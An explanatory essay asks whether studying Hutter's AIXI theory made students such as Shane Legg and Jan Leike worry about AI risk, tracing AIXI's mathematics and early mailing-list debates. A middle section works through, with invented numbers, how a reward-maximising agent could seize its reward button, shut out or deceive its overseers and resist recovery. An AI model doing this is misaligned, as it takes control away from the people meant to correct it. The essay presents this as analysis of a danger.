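# Did AIXI theory make its students worry about AI, or did worried students choose it?

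## Universal AI, its students and the two explanations

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal general agent, a decision-maker that could learn to act well in any environment a computer program can describe. Marcus Hutter, a German physicist who turned to computer science, published the model in 2000 and developed it at IDSIA, an AI institute in Switzerland, and later at the Australian National University in Canberra. The wider theory around it is called universal AI. It is a small, abstract part of research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system able to do most of the thinking tasks a person can do. Yet several people who studied universal AI with Hutter became prominent in AI safety, research on preventing harm from advanced AI. They may have already worried about AI and chosen the theory for that reason, or studying the theory may have made them worry.

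Shane Legg is the earliest of the well-known students. Hutter writes in *Marcus' Artificial Intelligence Page* that he hired Legg in 2003 for a doctorate on AIXI. Legg later co-founded DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, and became its chief AGI scientist. TIME profiled him in that role in 2023 as a man long preoccupied with AGI and its risks. Jan Leike wrote his doctorate on AIXI about ten years after Legg began. He then did safety research at DeepMind, co-led a safety team at OpenAI and, according to MATS's profile *Jan Leike*, current in December 2025, co-led another at Anthropic. Tom Everitt, who also worked with Hutter in Canberra, was first author of a 2018 survey of AGI safety research, listed among Hutter's papers in ML Anthology's *Hutter, Marcus*. The three also worked with one another. ML Anthology's *Legg, Shane* lists two papers from 2017, one by Legg, Leike and others on training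 agents from human preferences, and one by Everitt, Legg and others on agents whose reward signal has gone wrong.

Hutter gives as his motive two goals he had followed since early youth, a physical theory of everything and artificial intelligence (*Research Projects of Marcus Hutter*), and did not present the theory as an answer to a danger. *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2005), the book that set the theory out at length, says that solving the AI problem would have enormous consequences for society and might happen within his lifetime, and speaks of reaping the benefits. His public work on safety is more recent. He moved to DeepMind in 2019 (*HomePage of Marcus Hutter*), and in November 2024 he gave a keynote on the hazard of very intelligent agents whose goals differ from people's (abstract in *BibTeX of Marcus Hutter*). Everitt is the first author of the 2018 survey and Hutter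 the last, so the student may have somewhat influenced the teacher.

### How AIXI works

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) starts with an agent that interacts with an environment in cycles. In each cycle the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward. Rewards can be rare. In chess, the agent might get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other moment. The agent's task is to maximise the sum of its rewards over its lifetime. Everything outside the agent counts as environment, including the people who hand out the reward. Hutter chose this so that people could decide what counts as good behaviour.

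If the agent knew exactly how its environment worked, it could choose well using ordinary decision theory. It would work out the expected total reward of every possible course of action and take the best. Hutter says this is unremarkable. But a real agent does not know how its environment works and has to guess from what it has perceived so far. Hutter based this guessing on an idea from Ray Solomonoff, who took part in the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that many regard as the birth of AI.

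In a 2020 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Marcus Hutter explained Solomonoff induction with the example of predicting what follows a hundred ones. A very short program that prints 1 forever reproduces the data. A program that prints a hundred ones and then a hundred zeros does too, but it is longer because it has to contain the number 100 and an instruction to switch. Solomonoff's method keeps both programs but gives the shorter one more weight. It then combines the predictions of all the programs that fit the data according to their weights.

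The weights follow an exact rule. Write each program as a string of bits. A program of length ℓ gets the weight 2^(−ℓ), so every extra bit halves it: a program of 10 bits weighs 1/1,024 and a program of 20 bits about a millionth. The rule has a natural reading, which Hutter already used in the first AIXI paper, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). Feed a general-purpose computer with the results of fair coin flips, as if they were a program. The chance that the flips spell out one particular program of ℓ bits is 2^(−ℓ). The chance that the computer's output begins with the data x is then the sum over all programs that would produce such an output:

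$$\xi(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here U is the computer, p is a program, ℓ(p) is its length, and the star stands for whatever the program prints after x. The Greek letter ξ (xi) gives AIXI the second half of its name. The probability that the next symbol is a 1 is ξ of the data with a 1 added, divided by ξ of the data alone.

Hutter proves that this works. Suppose some program generates the sequence, and let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that does. At each step the predictor assigns a probability a to the symbol that comes next, so it falls short of certainty by 1 − a. Hutter shows that the squares of these shortfalls, added up over the whole infinite sequence, never exceed ½ · ln 2 · K, or about 0.35 K. Each square (1 − a)² is at most −½ ln a, and adding the logarithms of all the predictor's probabilities gives the logarithm of the probability of the entire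 sequence. That probability is at least 2^(−K), because the shortest program alone contributes that much to it. If the shortest program is 100 bits long, the total is therefore at most 35 over infinitely many steps, so the shortfall has to shrink towards zero. If the sequence is partly random, like the flips of a biased coin, the predictions instead approach the true probabilities, provided that a program can compute them.

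What remains is planning. A perfect chess player looks ahead to the end of the game, assuming that it will always make its own best move and that the opponent will make the move that hurts it most. Most of the world is not an opponent, though, and so Hutter replaced the hostile reply by an average over all possible replies, weighted by how probable they are. The probabilities come from Solomonoff's weights, adapted so that the programs take the agent's actions as input. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line. If e stands for everything the agent perceives in one cycle, the observation o together with the reward r, the line comes to this:

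$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\,\max_{a_{k+1}}\sum_{e_{k+1}}\cdots\,\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

It is easiest to read from the right.

- q is a program that might be the environment, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits, so 2^(−ℓ(q)) is its Solomonoff weight.
- U is the general-purpose computer that runs q. Given all the actions from cycle 1 to cycle m, which the subscript 1:m abbreviates, it prints the observations and rewards of the same cycles.
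- The condition under the last Σ (the sign for a sum) admits only programs whose output matches the observations and rewards under consideration, including all those the agent has already received. A program that gets the past wrong drops out for good, and this elimination is the whole of AIXI's learning.
- k is the present cycle and m the last one of the agent's life, so the square bracket holds the total reward still to come.
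- Each of the other Σ signs adds up over the observations and rewards that might arrive in one cycle, and each max picks the best action for that point. They alternate because actions and perceptions alternate.
- arg max at the front means that the result is the action which achieves the maximum, and := marks a definition.

A toy example with made-up numbers shows how AIXI weighs rewards. In the last cycle, the agent can press left or right, and only two programs still fit the past. One is 3 bits long and has weight 1/8, and the other is 5 bits long and has weight 1/32. The 3-bit program gives a reward of 1 only for pressing left, and the 5-bit program gives a reward of 3 only for pressing right. Multiplying each reward by its program's weight gives left a score of 0.125 and right about 0.094, so AIXI presses left. If the reward for right were 5 instead of 3, right would score about 0.156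 and AIXI would press right, even though its weights make the 3-bit program four times as likely.

Nobody can build this agent, because the sum runs over infinitely many programs, some of them so slow that one never knows whether they would eventually have matched the data. Running all programs in parallel "is not going to go too well", as Leike said on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019). Hutter designed a version that limits computing time to t and program length to l, but its running time grows as t · 2^l, which is still hopeless in practice. A much cruder approximation learned to play Pac-Man and a simple form of poker from scratch. For most purposes AIXI is a definition that people prove theorems about. Leike's thesis showed that AIXI is not optimal in any objective sense, because whether it counts as optimal depends on which computer U one starts from.

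Studying the equation could plausibly worry a student, because it contains the reward r but no term for what the people giving the reward intended. The student therefore soon encounters reward tampering, where an agent gains reward by controlling the signal instead of doing the task. It is equally plausible that the subject attracted people who already had unusual views. In 2012 Hutter complained that most AI researchers avoided discussing intelligence at all, and that the machine learning community at large had no interest in AGI. A student who sought him out in those years was already making an unusual choice.

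### Selection, formation and later sorting

Below, "worry" means the belief that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. This is different from the belief that advanced AI will soon exist, which many people have held while being optimistic about it.

According to the selection explanation, the students were worried first and chose universal AI for that reason. According to the formation explanation, studying universal AI created the worry or sharpened a vague one. A further possibility is later sorting, in which jobs and funding in AI safety appeared after the degree and drew in people with the right skills, whatever they had believed at the start. Legg's career makes later sorting a realistic possibility. He was a senior figure at a company that employed safety researchers, he knew what a doctorate on AIXI involved, and within a few years he was writing papers with Leike and Everitt.

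All three explanations can be true of one person. A student might read about AI risk online, feel uneasy, and pick AIXI because it is the only precise model of a superhuman agent on offer. Two years of proofs might then turn the unease into a definite view about reward signals. The student might later take a safety job at a laboratory, but would have gone into finance if the job hadn't been advertised. Selection explains the choice of subject, formation explains the content of the worry, and later sorting explains the career. There is no good way to single out one of them as the cause, and the dispute about Hutter's students is clearer when it is split into smaller questions.

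Training might have made an untroubled student start to worry about AI, which is the dramatic version of formation. It might instead have changed what a person worried about, so that somebody who feared military robots came to fear an agent that seizes its own reward channel. It might have changed only which problems the person worked on, since people trained to prove theorems about ideal agents tend to look for safety problems that can be studied with such theorems. Or it might have kept them in the field by giving them a supervisor, co-authors and publishable questions at a time when a worried student elsewhere would have had none of these and might have given up. Evidence for one of these effects is not evidence for the others, and a student who arrived already worried is a counterexample only to the first.

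### Evidence that could separate them

The best evidence is a dated statement, such as an e-mail, forum post or essay, that the person wrote before encountering the theory. If it expresses worry, then universal AI did not create the worry. Silence is much weaker evidence, because most people in their early twenties leave no record of their views on AI catastrophe. The statement also has to be about harm, because a prediction that machines will match people by 2030 is only about timing and could come from an enthusiast as easily as from a worried person. Even an early worry doesn't show that the student chose the theory because of it, since a worried person can choose a supervisor for the mathematics, the scholarship or the city.

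Students' own accounts of what changed their minds can support formation, the explanation that the theory made them worry. The support is strongest when a student credits a particular result in universal AI, or an argument they met while working on one. It is weak when a student became worried during the doctorate but credits a popular book or a friend, because the same student might have read that book during a doctorate on databases.

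The third test concerns students who arrived unworried, who are easy to forget because nobody interviews them about their path into AI safety. In 2003 Hutter hired two people to investigate AIXI, Legg as a doctoral student and Jan Poland as a postdoctoral researcher. Anyone who thinks that studying AIXI closely makes people afraid of AI has to account for Poland as well as Legg, and for everyone Hutter has hired since.

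The final comparison group is students elsewhere who had the same ability and the same interest in general AI but wrote their theses on something else. Without them, we cannot tell what Hutter's students would have done if they had not studied AIXI. The students compared must come from nearly the same years, because the job market changed a great deal and the training changed too. By the time of Leike's 2019 interview, DeepMind's technical AGI safety team alone had roughly three subteams, while a student finishing in 2005 had no such employer to apply to. Hutter's summary of his 2005 book lists free will, consciousness and the future of AI among the last chapter's topics, but does not mention safety. In *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Hutter, Quarel and Catt name AGI safety as one of the book's subjects and close with the possible consequences of superintelligent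 agents. A finding about a student of 2003 may therefore not apply to a student of 2024.

Much of the evidence for the first two tests is memory, which is unreliable about the order of events. In December 2019, Leike told the Future of Life Institute's interviewer that he got interested in AGI and AGI safety around 2012, while doing a master's degree and reading widely online, and that he "then" came across AIXI. Taken at face value, this is selection. But the order of safety and AIXI depends on the word "then", within a period he dated only roughly, and he was speaking seven years later, when he led a safety team, on a podcast about AI alignment. He also mentioned AGI and AGI safety together, so we can't tell from his words which interest came first or how concerned he was about harm. He may well be right, but a safety researcher is more likely to remember an early interest in safety than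 other interests from the same year that led nowhere. The error could also go the other way, if a grateful former student gave the theory too much credit. A dated document from the time is better evidence than either kind of recollection.

### An invented example

The following example, with invented numbers, shows why one tempting inference is wrong. Suppose 20 students pass through a research group like Hutter's, and eight arrive worried about AI while twelve do not.

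| On arrival | Became safety researchers | Did other work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Not worried | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Total | 8 | 12 | 20 |

Six of the eight safety researchers would say in interviews that they were worried before they saw the equation. This would not prove that selection explains the pattern and formation had little to do with it, because the interviews can't show what the six would have done with a different education. Suppose that only four of eight equally worried students at other universities became safety researchers. Then the training may have kept two of the six in the field who would otherwise have left. If six of the eight students elsewhere also became safety researchers, the training probably made no difference to the careers of those who received it, though it could still have changed what they worried about and which problems they took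 up.

With groups this small, luck is also a serious alternative explanation. If worried students everywhere had a 50% chance of going into safety research, six or more students in a group of eight would still do so about one time in seven.

Testing whether worried students chose the theory requires a separate comparison, with AI doctoral students in general. Eight worried students out of 20 is 40 per cent. If 40 per cent of all doctoral students in AI were worried in those years, the group attracted no more than its share, and nothing suggests that worry drew anyone to the theory. If the usual figure was 5 per cent, something about the group was attracting worried people.

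The two students who arrived unworried and became safety researchers may be the best evidence for formation. They were two of the twelve who arrived unworried, or about 17 per cent. If 12 of 120 comparable students elsewhere, also unworried at the start and finishing in the same years, had gone into safety research, a group of twelve would contain two or more such people about one time in three, and ordinary hiring would be enough to explain the result. If only 2 of the 120 had done so, the result would occur by chance about one time in sixty, and it would be reasonable to ask what happened to those two during their doctorates. Their own accounts would then matter, since a rare outcome could still come from a friendship or a well-timed job offer. The same question should be asked about the ten who did other work, because some of them may have finished the degree worried and still taken jobs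 in, for example, banking software.

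## Shane Legg before his doctorate, 1996 to 2003

AI safety was not yet a career when Legg went to study under Hutter in 2003, so he cannot have chosen his subject to pursue one. His interest in the mathematics began in New Zealand, several years before AIXI existed.

### The master's thesis

Legg studied at Waikato University and wrote a master's thesis called "Solomonoff Induction" under the mathematician Cristian Calude at the University of Auckland. *Shane Legg*, a copy of his Wikipedia entry, dates both the end of his undergraduate studies and his master's degree to 1996. The thesis is also sometimes dated March 1997, perhaps because the formalities followed a few months after the work. Either way, he had finished it before Hutter published AIXI in 2000 and before the release of Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, the futurist book that shaped Legg's forecast, which Fourmilab's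 *Books by Kurzweil, Ray* dates to 1999.

The thesis deals with the predictor that weighs every program consistent with the data. A contributor to the web forum LessWrong, who used Legg's text to work through an old argument, wrote in *Solomonoff Induction, by Shane Legg* that the technical details had mattered most, such as the difference between a measure and a semimeasure. A measure is an ordinary probability, so the chance that a sequence begins 11 equals the chance that it begins 110 plus the chance that it begins 111. Solomonoff's weights break this rule because some programs print 11 and then run forever without printing anything more. Suppose the programs that print 11 have a total weight of 0.10, with 0.06 for those that next print a 1, 0.03 for those that next print a 0, and 0.01 for those that print nothing more. The predictor then gives 60 per cent to a 1, 30 per cent to a 0 and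 10 per cent to neither. The theory has to use semimeasures because no general method can identify in advance the programs that will print nothing more.

The LessWrong contributor also stated a result that bears more directly on what Legg later believed. A predictor's score is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the symbols that actually came. A person whose thinking a computer could reproduce cannot beat Solomonoff's method on this score by more than a constant, however long the sequence, because the person's way of predicting is part of the mixture. Anyone who had worked through this material by 1997 had a mathematical reason to think that human ability does not limit how well an ideal machine can predict. The result does not show when a real machine might surpass human prediction or whether it would cause harm.

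The thesis also left out the part of AIXI most likely to alarm a student. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, available as The Cognitive Revolution's *2028 AGI, New Architectures, and Aligning Superhuman Models with Shane Legg*, Legg described AIXI as Solomonoff's predictor with search and a reward signal added. A pure predictor has no reward to tamper with. Legg had therefore learned half of the theory without encountering reward tampering, the problem that makes it plausible that AIXI theory made its students worry.

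This early start weakens the simplest version of the selection explanation, in which a student reads futurist books, becomes afraid, and looks for a theory of superhuman machines. Legg had an academic reason to work with Hutter. He already knew Solomonoff induction, few people worked on it, and Hutter had just developed a theory of agents based on it.

### Webmind and Kurzweil

After Auckland, Legg worked as a software engineer, for a time under Ben Goertzel, an American AI researcher who ran a company called Webmind. In *Webmind*, an essay from April 2001, Goertzel (2001) described the company's aim as "Real AI", meaning programs with general intelligence, self-awareness and autonomy, and complained that the rest of the field worked on narrow problems. Webmind ran out of money that month. At its largest it had a team of 45 scientists, developers and testers, according to Goertzel (2002),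 in *New Novamente team members sought*, a recruiting notice for the project that followed it. Legg's job there shows that he was willing to work on general AI when most researchers avoided the subject, though it was also a salaried programming job.

Legg told Patel that he formed his forecast in about 2001, after reading a book by Kurzweil. He took from it the claim that computing power and the quantity of data in the world would both grow exponentially for at least a few decades. If so, he reasoned, algorithms that could use ever more computing and data would become more valuable, and people would have a strong incentive to find them. Better algorithms would in turn make the computers and data more valuable and attract further investment. From the trends, he concluded that some time in the 2020s it should become possible to train a model on much more data than a person experiences in a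 lifetime. He expected this to lead to AGI eventually, and he put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 50 per cent.

Each step in this argument concerns timing, and Legg did not mention danger in it. TIME reports that he took the forecast seriously enough to go back to university to learn more about AI. This resembles selection, because a belief he formed before the doctorate led him to it. But the belief was that AGI was coming, and selection as defined here requires a belief that AGI could be catastrophic.

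The date is not firm, because Legg gave it more than twenty years later and the earliest written forecast that Patel quoted to him is a blog post from 2009. Small mistakes are easy to make about events of this period. TIME reported that Legg independently came up with the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 2002, but an e-mail thread called *Re: Artificial General Intelligence Workshops* shows that the entrepreneur Peter Voss was already using it to advertise workshops in December 2001. If "about 2001" is right, Legg read Kurzweil during his time at Webmind or soon after it closed, so he would have been working on general AI before he had a forecast for it. If he read the book when it was new, the forecast may have come before the work, but the thesis came before both in either case.

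### The mailing lists

People who think Legg was worried about AI early on usually point to whom he talked with online. Around 2000, those who expected machines to overtake human intelligence talked mainly on e-mail lists, four of which are relevant here.

The oldest and largest was the Extropians list. Extropians believed that technology would let people overcome ageing, scarcity and most other limits of human life. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, which introduces a searchable archive, counts about 130,000 messages from about 2,000 people over roughly eight years, on subjects from cryonics and nanotechnology to AI and politics. Members included Kurzweil, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, around whom the Singularity Institute later formed.

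Many members looked forward to the singularity, the point at which machines more intelligent than people begin to drive technological change. In April 1999 Yudkowsky started a separate list for those who wanted to bring it about. Yudkowsky (1999) wrote in *LIST: Singularitarians* that its members were interested in reaching the singularity "as fast as possible". He barred debate about whether the singularity was desirable, and about ethics and philosophy in general, and sent anyone who wanted to discuss these topics back to the Extropians. One of his examples of a suitable post was a set of comments on Webmind, the software Goertzel's company was developing.

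SL4 was Yudkowsky's next list. Its name stands for "shock level four", the top of a scale he devised for how strange a future a person could contemplate calmly. In April 2001 a subscriber to the Extropians list recommended SL4 to a newcomer for its discussions of seed AI, meaning AI that could improve its own design, and of how the Singularity Institute should handle the press (Arctic Fox (2001), in *Re: Making HAL Your Pal*). The AGI list, which Goertzel ran, was more technical and drew people trying to build such systems.

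Members did talk about danger. In October 2000, when Webmind was still in business, Yudkowsky wrote in *Re: 'friendly AI' research* that he and Goertzel had been discussing Friendly AI on SL4. Friendly AI was Yudkowsky's name for an AI that would reliably treat people well. Goertzel pictured an AI that grew more intelligent slowly, inside a human economy. Yudkowsky expected a very rapid jump in intelligence and wanted designers to prepare for it even if it was not certain. The same month, Goertzel posted a passage from a forthcoming book. He wrote that it would be easy to make a mistake with an internet-based AI and create a disaster, then wondered whether anybody could prevent a disaster that was inevitable. Another member replied in the thread, *Re: Pointless Re: Eugene's nuclear threat*, that here was one more candidate for the list of "Evil People".

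Legg's boss, Goertzel, had written publicly about AI disaster but kept building AI. In the February 2002 notice, he was looking for programmers to help him finish a seed AI capable of starting a "hard takeoff", a very fast rise to superhuman intelligence, and he joked that his team still had to eat during the "pre-Singularity period".

### Legg's own posts

Goertzel's notice is the best dated evidence of where Legg stood before the doctorate. In it, Goertzel named Yudkowsky, Voss and Legg as people on the SL4 list who were moving in roughly the same direction as he was, though with less advanced projects. So in early 2002, an acquaintance who had employed Legg saw him as someone trying to build general AI. This does not show that Legg was unworried, since Goertzel also named Yudkowsky, who had been writing about Friendly AI for more than a year.

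Legg's one well-preserved contribution on AIXI comes from the AGI list in 2003. Yudkowsky had claimed that a fair challenge could be set up in the physical world that people could solve by reasoning and AIXItl could not. (AIXItl is Hutter's version of AIXI with limits on computing time and program length.) Legg guessed that it might involve giving the machine a series of mathematical statements and rewarding it each time it correctly judged whether one was true. Some of the statements would be of the kind Kurt Gödel used to show that a consistent formal system cannot prove every truth about numbers. Legg added that this seemed too much like Roger Penrose, the physicist who uses Gödel's theorem to argue that human minds can do what no machine can.

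Yudkowsky replied that he had something different in mind. Gödel's theorem shows that *if* a formal system is consistent, then a certain sentence is true but the system cannot prove it. People only infer that the system is consistent, from never having met a contradiction, and AIXItl could make the same inference. After being punished for a few wrong answers, it would work out the examiner's rule, and Yudkowsky expected it to do far better than people at such a test.

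No one in this exchange discusses harm, and Yudkowsky had said that his challenge was not about Friendliness. Legg was helping to solve a puzzle about what an ideal agent can do. Hutter's own collection of posts from the list, *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*, is similar. One contributor dismisses AIXItl as a practical way to build AGI. Another thinks the computing requirements are less forbidding than they look and that human-level AGI on ordinary silicon is within reach.

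Legg is not known to have discussed danger from AI in any post before his doctorate. Such silence is usually weak evidence, but it deserves a little more weight here because he was writing in places where people could discuss the subject openly. In a January 2003 thread on the AGI list about "Friendliness toward humans", Ed Heflin warned that any system for scoring an AI's behaviour by comparison with human societies could be "gamed", and proposed developing the scoring in quarantined virtual worlds. Anyone who studied AI mainly because of the risk of catastrophe had an obvious opportunity to say so. Legg may still have said so privately or in a message that nobody has found, and a single such message would change this assessment.

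### From membership to worry

The lists show that by 2003 Legg had almost certainly read arguments that advanced AI could be disastrous, so he did not first encounter the idea through Hutter's equation. This counts against the strongest version of the claim that AIXI made its students worry, in which a student who had never heard of the danger becomes frightened by studying the theory.

His exposure to those arguments doesn't show whether he accepted them or feared AI, because people who read the same messages disagreed completely. In September 2000 somebody on the Extropians list proposed socialising a superintelligence, as one would a child. J. R. suggested the reverse in *Re: Why would AI want to be friendly?*: "Let a million gods socialize us." In June 2002 Leitl (2002), in *RE: fluffy funny or hungry beaver?*, called experiments with self-improving AI potentially lethal to human beings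 and wanted fewer of them while people remained so vulnerable. The next day Ames (2002) replied that slowing such work was "totally impractical", because there were millions of computers around the world.

Membership is some evidence of worry. In 2001 a subscriber to SL4 was surely more likely to fear an AI catastrophe than a programmer picked at random, if only because most programmers had never heard of the idea. But testing whether worry led students to AIXI requires a comparison with other people who expected AGI, and enthusiasm was common among them. Views were also changing. Yudkowsky went from wanting the singularity as fast as possible in 1999 to writing about Friendly AI in 2000, and in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* he dates a harsh reassessment of his 1997 plans for AI to late 2002. If the most vocal person on these lists was still changing his mind that late, we can't infer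 Legg's opinion in 2001 from his friends' views or from what he said afterwards. Legg told Patel that he had worried about AGI safety since "well before DeepMind", but that does little to show whether the worry came before his doctorate, because he co-founded DeepMind in 2010, after finishing it.

The Singularity Institute does not provide the missing connection either. Legg must have known what the Institute was for, because he belonged to a mailing list run by its founder, Yudkowsky, and argued with him on another. But there is no sign that Legg worked for the Institute, took its money or held any position in it before he left for Switzerland. The prize it later gave him was for his doctoral work. Goertzel, who knew both men, listed them in 2002 as people with separate projects.

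## What the theory said about danger, and who noticed, 2000 to 2012

Legg had read on the mailing lists that AI could be disastrous, but so had many people who weren't worried. If universal AI made any of its students worry, something in the mathematics must have been the cause. The most likely candidate is the reward, because it takes only a few steps to get from Hutter's equation to the idea that a very capable AIXI might turn against the people who train it.

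### From the reward to the button

AIXI's reward is a number that arrives with the rest of its perceptions. Suppose a person watches the agent work and presses a button whenever the work is good, and a wire carries the signal to the agent. The person means the signal as a grade, but AIXI's equation contains only the number. The person, the button and the wire are part of the environment, so the agent learns to predict and influence them.

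At first the agent cannot tell what the reward depends on. "Good work brings reward" and "a pressed button brings reward" fit the past equally well, because the button has been pressed only after good work. The two hypotheses predict different rewards when somebody presses the button by accident or forgets to press it. AIXI drops every program that gets the past wrong, so after a few such events it keeps only programs in which reward depends on the button, and the work matters only because it leads the person to press it. This belief is correct, so a better learner would reach it sooner.

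Some made-up numbers show what follows. The agent has 1,000 cycles left to live, and the reward in each cycle lies between 0 and 1. Honest work earns 0.6 on average, or 600 in total. The agent could instead spend 50 cycles getting hold of the button, earning nothing in that time, and then press it for the remaining 950. If the attempt fails, people switch the agent off and it earns nothing at all. Seizing the button is the better plan if the chance of success times 950 is more than 600, which means a chance above 63 per cent. Other lifetimes and rates of pay give other thresholds:

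| Cycles left | Average reward for honest work | Total from honest work | Total from a successful seizure | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6 | 60 | 50 | never worth trying |
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 600 | 950 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 0.6 | 6,000 | 9,950 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 900 | 950 | 95% |

A short-lived agent would have no reason to seize the reward button, because it would not live long enough to make up the reward it lost by doing so. Giving the agent high rewards also makes seizure less attractive. An agent that always received a reward of 1 would have no reason to touch the button, but it also could not learn anything from a reward that never varied.

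So far the people have lost only the button, and they will want it back. Suppose that in every cycle after the seizure there is one chance in 1,000 that they recover it for good. The agent's expected total then falls from 950 to about 613, hardly more than it would get from honest work. If it could shut the people out permanently by going another 100 cycles without reward, it would collect 850. It would then have the same reason to shut them out as it had to seize the button, which is a higher expected reward, and no step of the calculation involves hostility. With different numbers, the agent might do better by flattering the people or deceiving them into pressing the button more often.

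People who accept the argument up to this point disagree about what the agent would do next. Some think it would just keep pressing the button, since every plan that includes pressing earns the same maximum. Others expect it to keep removing smaller and smaller threats, perhaps even building a spaceship. The example favours the second view for as long as any risk remains. Cutting the chance of losing the button from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 raises the expected total from 613 to about 906, so a farsighted agent would put considerable effort into doing so.

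However, the conclusion applies only to an agent that looks far ahead and has a good chance of winning. A weak agent with the same equation would do its work. A student could accept the whole argument and still not worry, because no agent that capable existed or seemed likely to exist soon.

### What Hutter wrote in 2000 and 2005

Hutter's first report on AIXI, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, already contains most of the ideas needed to argue that such an agent could be dangerous. Hutter explained that the agent has to learn from the environment, and not the other way round, because people will eventually be the environment and "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". In the next sentence he remarked that this doesn't stop the system from becoming more intelligent than its environment. He did not ask what such a system might do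 about people's power to dictate.

Hutter noticed that AIXI would exploit a scoring rule. If it plays successive chess games within a fixed total number of moves, and its score is wins minus losses, a strong player gains by keeping games short and may even prefer a quick draw to a slow win, while a weak player gains by dragging them out. Hutter presented this as a sign of the model's competence. He also mentioned that an agent moving the pieces with a robotic arm might knock them over, and suggested treating any illegal move as a lost game.

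In another of Hutter's examples, a perfect maximiser achieves nothing. An agent that waits r cycles without reward then gets r² rewarded cycles. An agent with 110 cycles to live waits for 10 and collects 100. An agent that lives forever can always do better by waiting a little longer, so it never stops waiting and gets no reward, "obviously the worst possible behaviour". Hutter treated this as a puzzle about how far ahead an agent should look. The report's closing remarks on "the big questions" cover physics that no computer can simulate, what evolution may have stored in human genes, and consciousness. He does not mention an agent that manipulates its teachers or tampers with the reward signal, either there or where he discusses rewards.

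On pages 238 and 239 of his 2005 book, Hutter wrote that an agent with enough intelligence might get more reward by manipulating the people who train it, or by making threats against them. He called this a general sociological problem that successful AI will cause, and said it had nothing specifically to do with AIXI, since any intelligence superior to people can manipulate them. If there are no people to manipulate, AIXI might hack directly into its reward feedback. Hutter thought it would probably resist, because hacking would be unlikely to increase its long-term survival, and he thought most people avoid hard drugs for a similar reason.

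This passage is only a few sentences in a long technical book, and its second half doesn't remove the danger conceded in its first, because a machine that threatens its teachers is dangerous even if it leaves its own wiring alone. The comparison with drugs is also weaker than it looks. Drugs ruin people by damaging the body and judgement they need for everything else, and a machine that holds down its own button need not suffer any such damage. Hutter's reason supports only the claim that AIXI would avoid tampering in ways that shorten its life, not that it would avoid tampering altogether. He seems to have known that the matter was unsettled. According to a participant in the online debates, he said after a talk at a 2010 conference on AGI that he could prove in some cases, but not all, that AIXI would not tamper.

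Hutter's remark that the problem has nothing specifically to do with AIXI is the most awkward part for the formation explanation. If he was right, a student could have met the problem in any course on agents that learn from reward. AIXI added an exactly defined agent with no practical limit on its abilities, so a student could not dismiss the problem by supposing that the machine would be too stupid, or would somehow know what people meant.

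### Who else had noticed

The tampering argument first appeared in Hutter's published work between the 2000 report and the 2005 book, and it may not have been his own. His web page for *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (2000), a shorter account of AIXI, links to discussion of the theory on the AGI mailing list in 2002 and 2003, so he knew what readers there were saying. One participant later recalled putting a version of the argument to Hutter in 2002 and getting no reply. Hutter's own selection of posts, *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*, is about definitions and computing requirements.

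Yudkowsky's 2003 challenge to AIXItl, whose content Legg had tried to guess, was instead about a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of oneself. Two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect. With typical payoffs, both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. A person who faces an exact copy can reason that the copy will do the same, so the choice is between 3 and 1. AIXI is by definition outside its environment and cannot recognise itself in the other player. It calculates that defecting earns more whatever the other does, so the two copies get 1 each.

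Some readers complained that one can always pick a game in which a given design looks foolish. Others answered that the Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard test of cooperation. The criticism was about competence, but it also weakens Hutter's reassurance about an agent staying off drugs out of concern for its health. As another critic pointed out, an agent that doesn't know it has a body might destroy its own hardware by accident.

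According to LessWrong, Yudkowsky also argued, before the formal papers of 2011, that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel and so would not learn what its users were trying to teach it. The post LessWrong cites is in the SL4 archive under January 2005, which is probably too late to have prompted the passage in a book published that year. Yudkowsky had been writing about Friendly AI since 2000, the year Hutter first published the theory. In his case, concern about AI came first, and AIXI then served as an unusually clear example of the danger.

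### "I never said that"

In 2012 Yudkowsky replied to criticism of the Singularity Institute by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Yudkowsky described Hutter as a rare exception who had specified his AGI in such unambiguous mathematical terms that he managed to see the danger. He wrote that Hutter had realised, after some discussion with Institute staff, that AIXI would kill off its users and seize control of its reward button.

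A reader who knew Hutter slightly found this hard to believe of him and asked him about it. "I never said that," Hutter replied. "These are mainly open questions." He referred the reader to "Can Intelligence Explode?", an article he had published that year in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, which discusses AIXI in relation to the singularity. In the article, a response to the philosopher David Chalmers, Hutter distinguishes an explosion of intelligence from a mere explosion of computing speed, asks whether intelligence has an upper limit, and compares what people inside and outside such an event would experience. He was asking theoretical questions about what the singularity would be, and had evidently not settled on the answer Yudkowsky ascribed to him.

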